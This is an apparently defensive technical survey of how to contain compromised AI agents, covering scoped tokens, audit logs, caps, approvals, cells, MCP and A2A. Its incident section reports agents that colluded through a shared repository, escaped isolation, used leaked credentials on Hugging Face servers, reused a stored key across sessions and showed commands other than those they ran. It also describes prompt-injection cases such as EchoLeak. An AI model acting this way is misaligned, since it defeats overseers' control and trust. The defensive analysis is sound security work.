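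Missing information is less dangerous than wrong information, because software can refuse to act when it lacks information. Khan and Syed require this refusal when a report on an agent's security is missing, and Muruaga requires it when the software can't record an agent's action in the audit log. An attacker who cuts off the information therefore stops the work but doesn't gain control of it.

Refusing to act when information is missing doesn't help if a monitor misses a compromise and keeps reporting, on time, that the agent is healthy. Khan and Syed therefore explicitly assume that these reports are correct, timely and complete, and leave detection to other systems.

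### When the enforcement software is compromised

Patil acknowledges that none of SentinelAgent's guarantees hold if an attacker takes over its token service, whether through a break-in, an insider or a supplier's software. With the signing key, the attacker could issue a token that lets D pay $50,000, and the enforcement point would accept it.

Patil proposes running three copies of the service and requiring signatures from two of them. In simulations where one copy crashed, lost its connection or produced corrupt signatures, all 50 tokens went through in each case. When two copies crashed, the system issued none of the 20 tokens requested. When one copy was corrupt and another had crashed, none of the 20 tokens passed verification. The extra signatures added less than 0.03 milliseconds per token.

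This protects well against failures that affect one copy at a time. If an attacker has probability *p* of taking over each copy, and the three are independent, the probability of taking over at least two is

3p² − 2p³

For *p* = 1%, that is about 0.03%. But if all three copies run the same program with the same flaw, an attacker who can take over one can take over the others, and the probability is still 1%. The copies would have to differ in their software or administration to get the full benefit. Signatures protect only the tokens, so an attacker who controlled the proxy that checks each call could let calls through without any token.

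Muruaga's model depends on several trusted systems besides the enforcement point, including the identity provider, the approval service and the audit store. A compromised audit store would make an attack harder to investigate. Hashes link the log's entries, as they link SentinelAgent's tokens, and expose any change in the middle. But removing the latest entries leaves a shorter sequence that still looks valid. Muruaga suggests regularly publishing the latest hash so that an auditor can tell if entries have been removed from the end.

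### Policies with gaps

An attacker doesn't need to break into the enforcement point if the policy already allows the attack. SentinelAgent's lists of permitted calls can contain wildcards, such as one that covers every address under "records". Patil warns that wildcards may permit too much, and that someone has to update the lists whenever the underlying services change.

Muruaga offers a way to measure how complete a list of combination rules is. The policy's author first lists the harmful outcomes to prevent, then calculates the share of them that the rules cover. The list for AgentDojo's simulated office got a perfect score of 1.0, even though it lacked the pair "read and delete". The score counts only the outcomes the policy's author thought of, so an attacker can still aim for one the author missed.

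### Agents that work together

Patil assumes that at least one agent in every chain is honest, but most of the arguments for SentinelAgent's properties don't use this assumption. For example, the token service would refuse to sign a scope that is too wide even if every agent were dishonest. Only the heartbeat check depends on the assumption, but an honest agent elsewhere in the chain would not make the compromised one carry out the check.

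Patil lists colluding agents among the attackers that SentinelAgent defends against, but also describes collusion through hidden channels as an open problem. Both can be true because the properties limit and leave a record of what each agent does, but don't limit what several agents can achieve by combining permitted actions.

For example, suppose an attacker controls B in today's invoice session and an agent in the sales department tomorrow. B reads a confidential invoice and saves its text in a file both departments use. The sales agent's declared task allows it to read shared files and email customers, so it reads the text and emails it to an outside address. Neither session contains both actions, so the rule against combining them never applies.

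Muruaga excludes this attack by assuming that the attacker can't operate across sessions. Muruaga argues that each session stays protected even if the attacker controls several agents, which leaves coordination between sessions as the remaining problem. Records that last beyond a session are left to future work. In the example, those records would have to follow the invoice's text, because the sales agent never took part in the session where B read the invoice.

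### Chains that share data

Honest agents can also interfere with one another. Another of Patil's meta-theorems concerns two delegation chains that each satisfy all seven properties. If they share no data, or only read the same data, both still satisfy the properties when they run together, because each property depends on a chain's own tokens, which the other chain cannot change.

If one chain changes data that another reads, the second chain may be relying on assumptions that are no longer true. SentinelAgent therefore notifies the token service, which rechecks the second chain's intent and scope. Patil tested 50 pairs of chains, and 45 had no conflict. The other five involved simultaneous changes to citizens' records and were safe only with the recheck. Because Patil chose the scenarios, the proportion doesn't show how often real systems would need it.

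The check can miss false data. Suppose a compromised agent in purchasing changes a supplier's bank account in a shared file, and C then pays the supplier. When the service checks C's chain again, the task is still to pay the supplier and C still has permission to do so. Both checks pass, and the money goes to the attacker. Patil lists this kind of influence between chains, without formal delegation, as an open problem.

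The new check is too late if C has already sent the payment when the notification arrives. The service also has to track which chains have read which data, and Patil expects this could slow down a system where many chains use the same database.

### The Hugging Face incident as a test of isolation

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, by OpenAI agents that were meant to work separately, shows how several assumptions can fail together. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 of the tens of thousands of agents used the message board in their shared software repository, and about 700 of those joined the attack. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated with Redwood Research, an AI safety group.

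More than 90% of the 533 agents already active on the message board before the attack joined in. These agents were not typical. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), none of its models had ever solved 198 of the 898 test tasks, and 93% of the tasks discussed on the board were among those 198. Agents with no legitimate way to finish their tasks had more reason to look for help.

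The investigators worked at OpenAI for six days and had to rely heavily on AI models to analyse data that OpenAI supplied. They don't claim to have found everything, and didn't verify OpenAI's separate account. But they had the agents' messages and about 1,300 transcripts, so the evidence that isolation failed is strong.

Separate credentials alone would not have prevented the agents from communicating, because they still shared the repository. After an outage on July 4, OpenAI stopped giving new agents the shared credential that earlier ones had used for their message board. The tests resumed on July 7, and agents had a new board the next day. METR found that using it required only the minimal permissions for installing software.

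The agents also got past the enforcement point. They exploited flaws in the repository to reach the internet, where one agent found 14 publicly exposed Hugging Face credentials and shared them with the others. The proof that permissions only narrow assumes that agents receive permissions through hand-offs, but these credentials came from outside the chain. The agents then ran code on 41 Hugging Face servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

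Detection failed in more than one way. OpenAI's technical report describes an alert on June 27, which staff traced to one of the cybersecurity tests. The staff on call advised that the test didn't need to be stopped, and OpenAI didn't revoke the agents' credentials until July 5. At two calls a second, one agent could make nearly 1.4 million calls in those eight days. A proof can treat this delay as a known number, but here it depended on whether people understood the alert.

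The July 11 intrusion took just as long to detect. An alert from OpenAI's monitoring led to its discovery on July 19, and the company connected the activity to Hugging Face the next day. Hugging Face had already cut off the agents' access on July 13.

A signing key that agents had stored in the repository remained there after their session ended. On July 19, agents running on a different internal model found the key, and OpenAI reports that they used it to regain administrator access. A limit that resets with each session wouldn't account for help like this from earlier sessions.

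Some of the agents' records were unreliable too. In at least 96 transcripts, METR found clear evidence that the agent had run a different command from the one shown. These cases were small tests, but METR could not rule out better-hidden ones. A provenance graph built from these transcripts might miss the links that matter most. Airlock keeps its own logs, but they help only if every message passes through its software.

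These failures had a common source, a repository that carried the messages, gave the agents a route to the internet and stored the key they left behind. Adding controls helps much less if one flaw can defeat them all. OpenAI's report recommends several independent controls for each security goal and repeated attempts to break them, since later changes to a system can reopen a gap.

OpenAI had turned off some safeguards to measure what its models could do, and had trained the main model to be persistent and to collaborate. These conditions were unusually severe, so the incident doesn't measure how often an ordinary delegation chain would fail, but it does show that agents can turn a service meant for one purpose into a channel for another. OpenAI has since removed the repository from that research environment, which closes this channel, but any other service that agents share could become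 a new one.

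## How is blast radius limited in deployed systems?

Deployed systems limit blast radius with controls, most of which security engineers used before AI agents existed. Some restrict what an agent can access, some shorten how long it has access, and others keep a failure from spreading to other agents.

| Control | What it limits | What still gets through |
|---|---|---|
| Separate identity for each agent | reach | misuse of that agent's own permissions |
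| Short-lived token for one task | reach and time | anything the agent does before the token expires |
| OAuth token exchange | nothing by itself, but it records who acts for whom | a token as wide as the delegator's |
| Sandbox and outbound network limits | reach | data sent to permitted destinations |
| Spending and rate caps | money or number of actions | harm below the cap |
| Approval of irreversible actions | actions that nobody can undo | anything a misled person approves |
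| Circuit breaker | time after something unusual happens | harm that looks normal |
| Separate cells | spread | everything inside the affected cell |

### Cascading failures in the OWASP list

OWASP, a non-profit known for its lists of software security risks, released the *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) on 9 December 2025. The list's eighth category is "Cascading Failures" (ASI08), which it describes as false signals that pass through automated pipelines with growing effect. Other categories cover how such a failure might start or spread, including "Identity & Privilege Abuse" (ASI03), "Memory & Context Poisoning" (ASI06) and "Insecure Inter-Agent Communication" (ASI07).

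Sotiropoulos (2026), in *Agentic Security*, gives the example of a detection agent that mistakes harmless network traffic for a coordinated attack. Other defence agents accept the alert and cause an outage by shutting down services and isolating networks. Sotiropoulos recommends throttles, rate limits and dividing agents into segments to reduce the blast radius. SC Media reports that the symptoms OWASP associates with cascades include rapid propagation and spread between tenants, the separate customers of a shared system. An operator could set alarms for both symptoms.

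OWASP (2025) says more than 100 industry experts contributed to the list, so it is a good guide to what practitioners worry about, but it doesn't measure how often each failure occurs. The announcement names a real incident for six of the ten categories, but not for Cascading Failures, and Sotiropoulos doesn't name any organisation where the false alert happened.

### Separate identities and short-lived tokens

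When several agents share a credential, a failure in any of them exposes everything the credential gives access to. In another of Sotiropoulos's examples, a coding assistant holds a powerful GitHub token. The token leaks to a less privileged agent during a hand-off, and an attacker then gets that agent to delete a private repository or make it public.

An identity system can give each agent its own cryptographic key. SPIFFE, an open standard, and its companion software SPIRE do this for programs in general and replace the keys automatically. A service can then tie a token to the key of the agent that received it and require the caller to prove it holds that key. The second agent could not use the leaked GitHub token because it would not have the matching key.

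A short-lived token for a single task further limits what a compromised agent can reach. D's token covers only four invoices, even if the translation service handles thousands of documents for other departments.

OAuth token exchange, the web standard by Jones and colleagues, is a common way to issue tokens along a chain. To act for the finance manager, D sends an authorization server the token it received from B and a second token that identifies D. The server checks both and returns a new token with the manager as the subject and D as the current actor. The new token can also list B and A as earlier actors. Under the standard, services are to treat those earlier actors as information only and decide whether to allow a request based on the subject and the current actor.

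The exchange does not require the new token to have a narrower scope, as Muruaga objects, so Dantuluri and Sundi give the standard only partial credit for narrowing. An organisation that wants narrower tokens has to configure the authorization server to calculate the reduced scope.

### Sandboxes, caps and circuit breakers

A sandbox runs an agent's code in a container, virtual machine, or similar environment that has little or no access to the rest of the computer. Sandboxed systems usually also limit the agent's outbound network traffic by routing it through a proxy that permits connections only to listed addresses, so D might be able to contact only the invoice store.

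The isolation can fail. Sotiropoulos recounts a demonstration in which instructions on a web page led Auto-GPT, an early agent program, to download and run a script. The script exploited configuration mistakes to escape from the container and run on the host machine. Agents can also get out through a permitted address. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents reached the internet through an internal software repository. A list of three permitted addresses therefore limits an agent to three services only if none of them forwards traffic elsewhere.

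Spending and rate caps work even if nobody recognises the failure. Pillar Security's *Runaway Agent / Reasoning Loop DoS* describes an input that sends an agent into a loop of 10,000 retries. It lists the risk under ASI08 and recommends caps on tool calls, tokens and the number of levels of sub-agents an agent may create. A cap of 200 calls would stop the loop at the 200th call. A cap on levels doesn't limit the total number of sub-agents unless the number each agent may start is also capped.

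A circuit breaker monitors a quantity such as errors, cost or calls per minute, and cuts the connection when it passes a threshold. For example, if C requests more than five payments in one minute, the breaker could refuse all of C's payments until a person has looked at them. This limits how long an obvious failure can continue, but it wouldn't stop the single, ordinary-sized payment that results from D's false account number. A sensitive breaker can also do damage. The shutdowns in Sotiropoulos's false-alert example were themselves protective measures, and an attacker who knows a breaker's threshold could trigger it on purpose.

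Milder responses make a false alarm less disruptive. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) lists six alternatives to allowing or refusing an action. The software can pause the agent, pass the decision to a person, narrow the agent's permissions, change the action's details, defer the action until a condition is met, or roll it back. If C's payments looked unusual, the software could hold them while C kept preparing the next batch.

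In Tallam's design, one component makes each decision and sends it to the controls for the network, identity, data and the agent's machine. An action goes ahead only if every control that applies to it has carried out its part. This prevents the gaps that arise when each control acts on only part of the information. But if the central component makes a wrong decision, all four controls will carry it out. Tallam's tests cover only the core of the policy software, and Tallam argues for the design's safety properties without formally proving them.

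### Approval by a person

Approval suits actions that are rare and hard to undo, such as a large bank transfer. The enforcement point holds the request until an authorised person accepts it. This is the only control in the table that can catch a well-formed payment to the wrong account, though the person has to check carefully.

It is hard for people to check agents' work carefully when the evidence comes from the agents themselves. OWASP lists this problem as "Human-Agent Trust Exploitation" (ASI09). In Sotiropoulos's example, an attacker plants a false entry in an assistant's memory. The assistant then tells a finance worker that a supplier payment is safe because it has verified the policy requirements, and the worker approves the fraudulent payment. The worker's approval would have been a more reliable check if the worker had seen the original invoice and the supplier's stored account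 number side by side.

Human approval also becomes less effective when there are too many requests. A person who has approved 100 routine payments in a morning is unlikely to read the next one closely, so it makes sense to require approval only for actions that could do enough harm to justify the attention.

### Separate cells and three breaches

A cell is a group of agents and data stores that shares no credentials or memory with any other group. A company might have one cell for each customer or department. An attacker who takes over one cell then has to break into the next one separately, and a false entry in one cell's memory can't mislead agents in other cells. The drawback is that each cell needs its own copy of the software, and agents sometimes repeat work because they can't use what agents in other cells have learned.

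The theft of tokens from Drift, a sales chat product owned by Salesloft, shows how far a failure can spread without such divisions. Drift held OAuth tokens for its customers' accounts at Salesforce, where companies keep client records. Google's Threat Intelligence Group reported that attackers used stolen tokens to export data from those accounts between 8 August and at least 18 August 2025. A Google analyst estimated that more than 700 organisations were potentially affected. The attackers also searched the exported data for passwords and cloud access keys, which could have given them access to other systems. Salesloft and Salesforce revoked the tokens on 20 August, 12 days after the first known use.

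The attackers stole credentials without needing to mislead an AI agent, and no agent passed them authority. The case is still useful evidence of how far a compromise can spread, because an agent platform that holds tokens for many customers has the same weakness.

Okta, an identity software company, reported that the attackers tried a stolen Drift token on its Salesforce account and failed because the account accepted connections only from listed internet addresses. If the other customers had restricted connections this way, there could have been far fewer victims, unless the attackers could connect from Drift's own servers. Cells would have limited the damage from a break-in at Drift. If Drift had kept 700 customers' tokens in 20 equal groups, each with its own keys and administrators, breaking into one group would have exposed 35 customers. Short-lived tokens alone would have helped less,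 because an attacker who also steals the longer-lived refresh tokens can keep obtaining new ones.

In April 2026, an attacker reached Vercel, a web hosting company, through Context.ai, a maker of AI tools. By Vercel's account, the attacker took over the Google work account of an employee who used Context.ai, then read settings in some of Vercel's internal systems. Vercel said a limited subset of customers was affected. This case also involved compromised accounts rather than an agent misusing delegated work. Tighter rules on which outside applications employees could connect to their work accounts would have reduced what the attacker could reach from Context.ai.

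EchoLeak, an attack on Microsoft's Copilot assistant, is more like the failures that agents introduce. An attacker sends an email containing hidden instructions. In the variant Sotiropoulos describes, the victim later asks Copilot to summarise the email thread, and Copilot sends earlier messages and attachments to the attacker. Copilot uses the victim's own permissions, so no one has to steal a token, and key binding and restrictions on where people connect from would make no difference. Denying the summarising agent permission to send email would stop the leak by that route.

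### What MCP and A2A require

Agents from different companies need common rules for connecting to tools and to one another. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) covers connections between agents and tools, while A2A covers tasks that agents pass to one another. Both have provisions that limit an agent's reach, but they leave most decisions about delegation to the organisations that use them.

Authorization is optional in the Model Context Protocol (MCP), according to its *Authorization* specification (version dated 28 July 2026). Programs that offer tools over the web should follow the protocol's authorization rules if they support authorization. Tools that run on the same machine as the agent take their credentials from the local environment, so their reach depends on which credentials have been put there.

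Where Model Context Protocol's authorization rules apply, each access token must name the server it is for, and the server must reject tokens meant for others. The protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) also forbids a server from passing on the token it receives. If a calendar tool needs to contact a separate booking service, it must get another token for that service. A token stolen from the calendar tool therefore won't work on the payment tool. These rules would not have stopped the Drift attackers, who used each token at the service it was issued for.

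MCP is less strict about how much a token permits. Clients should request only the scopes they need, but if a server doesn't specify which scopes an operation requires, the client should request every scope the server advertises, if any. An agent that later needs more access can use a "step-up" procedure to request a new token covering both its earlier scopes and the new ones. For example, if B has permission to read files and then needs to write one, it can do both after the step-up, and the procedure doesn't remove the write permission after B has written the file.

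The Agentic AI Foundation, which hosts the protocol, explains that agents' tasks can last a long time and need extra privileges as new information appears. Keeping the earlier scopes avoids interrupting this work, but it lets an agent's reach grow during a session, whereas Muruaga's scopes only shrink. The step-up doesn't break the rule of attenuation, because the agent has to get the new scope from the authorization server, which may ask the user. But an operator who calculates a bound on an agent's reach from its first token will underestimate what the agent can access after a step-up.

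The protocol also recommends short-lived tokens but does not require them or set a maximum lifetime. An operator who relies on expiry to limit the number of actions has to choose and enforce that maximum.

Many servers don't meet even the basic rules. Dantuluri and Sundi cite a 2026 survey of 7,973 live MCP servers by Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*. More than 40% of the servers let anyone use their tools without authentication, and the researchers found at least one authentication flaw in each of the 119 OAuth servers they tested. Some of the open servers may offer only public information, which would make the 40% figure less alarming but wouldn't explain the flaws in the OAuth servers.

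A2A organises work into tasks, each with its own identifier and status. Version 1.0 requires an authorization check on every operation, according to *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026) from AGNTCY, an open-source project that builds infrastructure for agents. A request to list tasks returns only those the caller may see, and a server must check access before it reveals whether a task exists. If D and C both worked through the same A2A server, D couldn't read or cancel C's payment task unless the server's rules allowed it.

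Each server defines those rules itself. *A2A Protocol 1.0 at the Gateway* notes that A2A messages don't identify the user or the calling agent, so that information has to come from the credentials sent with them. Agents can publish a signed "card" listing their abilities and security requirements. A valid signature shows who signed the card and that nobody has altered it since, but a harmful agent can also have a validly signed card. Neither protocol therefore gives an operator a limit on how far a failure can spread through a whole chain. Both provide points where authority can be checked, but someone still has to write the rule that narrows authority and apply it at every hand-off.

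### NIST's draft on agent identity

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is considering how to fill some of these gaps. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) outlines a possible project. It is a draft concept paper, published for comment in February, so it doesn't require organisations to adopt specific controls.

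NIST plans to adapt existing identity standards instead of inventing new ones. According to ExecutiveGov, the candidates in NIST's paper include OAuth, OpenID Connect (a standard for signing in) and SPIFFE. The project would also look at ways to trace an agent's action back to the person or organisation that delegated the permission, according to Biometric Update's *NIST concept paper explores identity and authorization controls for AI agents*. Tracing helps investigators but doesn't prevent the harm. NIST also asked for ideas on how to limit the effects of prompt injection, which matters more for containment because a properly identified agent can still follow an attacker's instructions.

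### How current systems compare with eight requirements

Dantuluri and Sundi directly compared what containment requires with what existing software offers. They derived eight requirements from four threats: a confused deputy, a stolen token, an agent that gains extra permissions through prompt injection, and a compromised sub-agent with too much authority. They then read the specifications of nine standards to see which requirements each standard could meet.

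| Requirement | Standards that can provide it directly |
|---|---|
| Authority traceable to a person | token exchange, macaroons, Biscuit |
| Scope that only narrows at each hand-off | macaroons, Biscuit |
| Tokens that work only for the agent they belong to | SPIFFE, mutual TLS, DPoP |
| Short-lived credentials | OpenID Connect, OAuth 2.1, token exchange, SPIFFE, MCP |
| Automatic replacement of keys | SPIFFE |
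| Revocation that promptly reaches enforcement points | none |
| Complete audit record that exposes tampering | none |
| Decisions made outside the model | OAuth 2.1, macaroons, Biscuit |

(Mutual TLS and DPoP are two ways for a caller to prove that it holds the key to which a token is tied.)

No standard meets all eight requirements, and none fully provides prompt revocation or a complete audit record. An organisation could combine several, such as Biscuit for narrowing permissions and SPIFFE for identity, but Dantuluri and Sundi found no standard profile that specifies how to combine them at each hand-off between agents.

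They also examined three agent frameworks, LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen, along with MCP's authorization rules. They ran LangGraph with a scripted agent in place of a language model, inspected the code of the other two, and read the MCP specification. In their default settings, the three frameworks met none of the eight requirements, so a hijacked agent's out-of-scope calls went through. Developers can add their own checks, and none of the three claims to be an authorization system. MCP did somewhat better, mainly because each of its tokens is tied to one server, but it has no rule for narrowing permissions as they pass from agent to agent.

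Some of these ratings are questionable. Dantuluri and Sundi's two tables are inconsistent on whether MCP partly provides key replacement, revocation and audit. They also rate MCP as fully providing short-lived credentials, although the protocol only recommends them. The main finding about the frameworks is better supported, since Mellafe Zuvic independently found the same lack of checks in LangGraph.

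To show that the requirements can work together, Dantuluri and Sundi wrote a broker of about 160 lines of Python. The broker issues a narrower, short-lived token at each hand-off, ties it to the recipient's identity and checks every tool call. It stopped all four threats, resisted 11 attacks on its own design and rejected 200,000 forged tokens. The last result is weak evidence for the design, because any sound signature scheme will reject random or altered tokens.

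The claim that the broker stops confused deputies covers only misuse outside the agent's narrowed task. The broker would still let C pay the wrong supplier if the token permitted that account and amount. Dantuluri and Sundi haven't yet tested the broker with a live model or built it into any of the frameworks they examined.

### Applying the controls to the invoice team

In the invoice example, C can pay up to $5,000 for a batch. Suppose the company processes one batch each working day and adds two rules at the point where payments leave for the bank. A payment above $500 needs the finance manager's approval, and payments without approval may not total more than $1,000 in any 24 hours.

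The most an attacker can take without approval then falls from $5,000 to $1,000 a day. Without the cap, C could make ten payments of $500 and lose the full $5,000 without anyone seeing a request. The approval threshold is needed too, because with the cap alone the company couldn't pay a $1,200 invoice at all. The cap has to cover any 24-hour period, because one that reset at midnight would let C pay out $1,000 at 11:59 p.m. and another $1,000 two minutes later.

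The loss still grows until someone notices. After ten working days it could reach $10,000, compared with $50,000 under the old rules. A's payments must count towards the same $1,000, unless the manager gives C payment permission directly.

The limit does not apply to payments the manager approves. If the manager approves whatever C requests, the possible loss is still $5,000 a day, so the manager needs to see the original invoice with each request.

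Here is what the rules would mean on an ordinary day with 12 invoices worth $4,800.

| Payments | Total | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2 of $1,200 | $2,400 | need approval |
| 2 of $600 | $1,200 | need approval |
| 6 of $150 | $900 | go out at once |
| 2 of $150 | $300 | need approval, because they would exceed the cap |

The manager has six payments a day to approve. If checking each against the original invoice takes five minutes, the checks take half an hour a day, or 125 hours over 250 working days. At $40 an hour, they cost $5,000 a year. The cap saves up to $4,000 for each day that an attacker fully exploits C, so on these figures the rules pay for themselves if they prevent that loss a little more than once a year.

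Suppliers also wait longer. If the manager looks at the queue every two hours and requests arrive evenly between checks, a payment waits an hour on average. One that arrives after the last check on Friday waits until Monday. The software adds far less delay. Dantuluri and Sundi's broker took about 2.6 microseconds to check a call and 5.4 to issue a narrowed token on a laptop. Their company's commercial product also inspects the content of requests, and a full check with a language model takes about 190 milliseconds.

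The queue can also help detect an attack. If an attacker used up the $1,000 early in the day, all eight small payments would need approval instead of two, and the manager would have a reason to ask where the money had gone.

Lowering the cap to $500 would halve the possible unapproved loss. Only three of the small payments would then go out without approval, so the manager would have nine to approve, which would take 45 minutes a day instead of 30.
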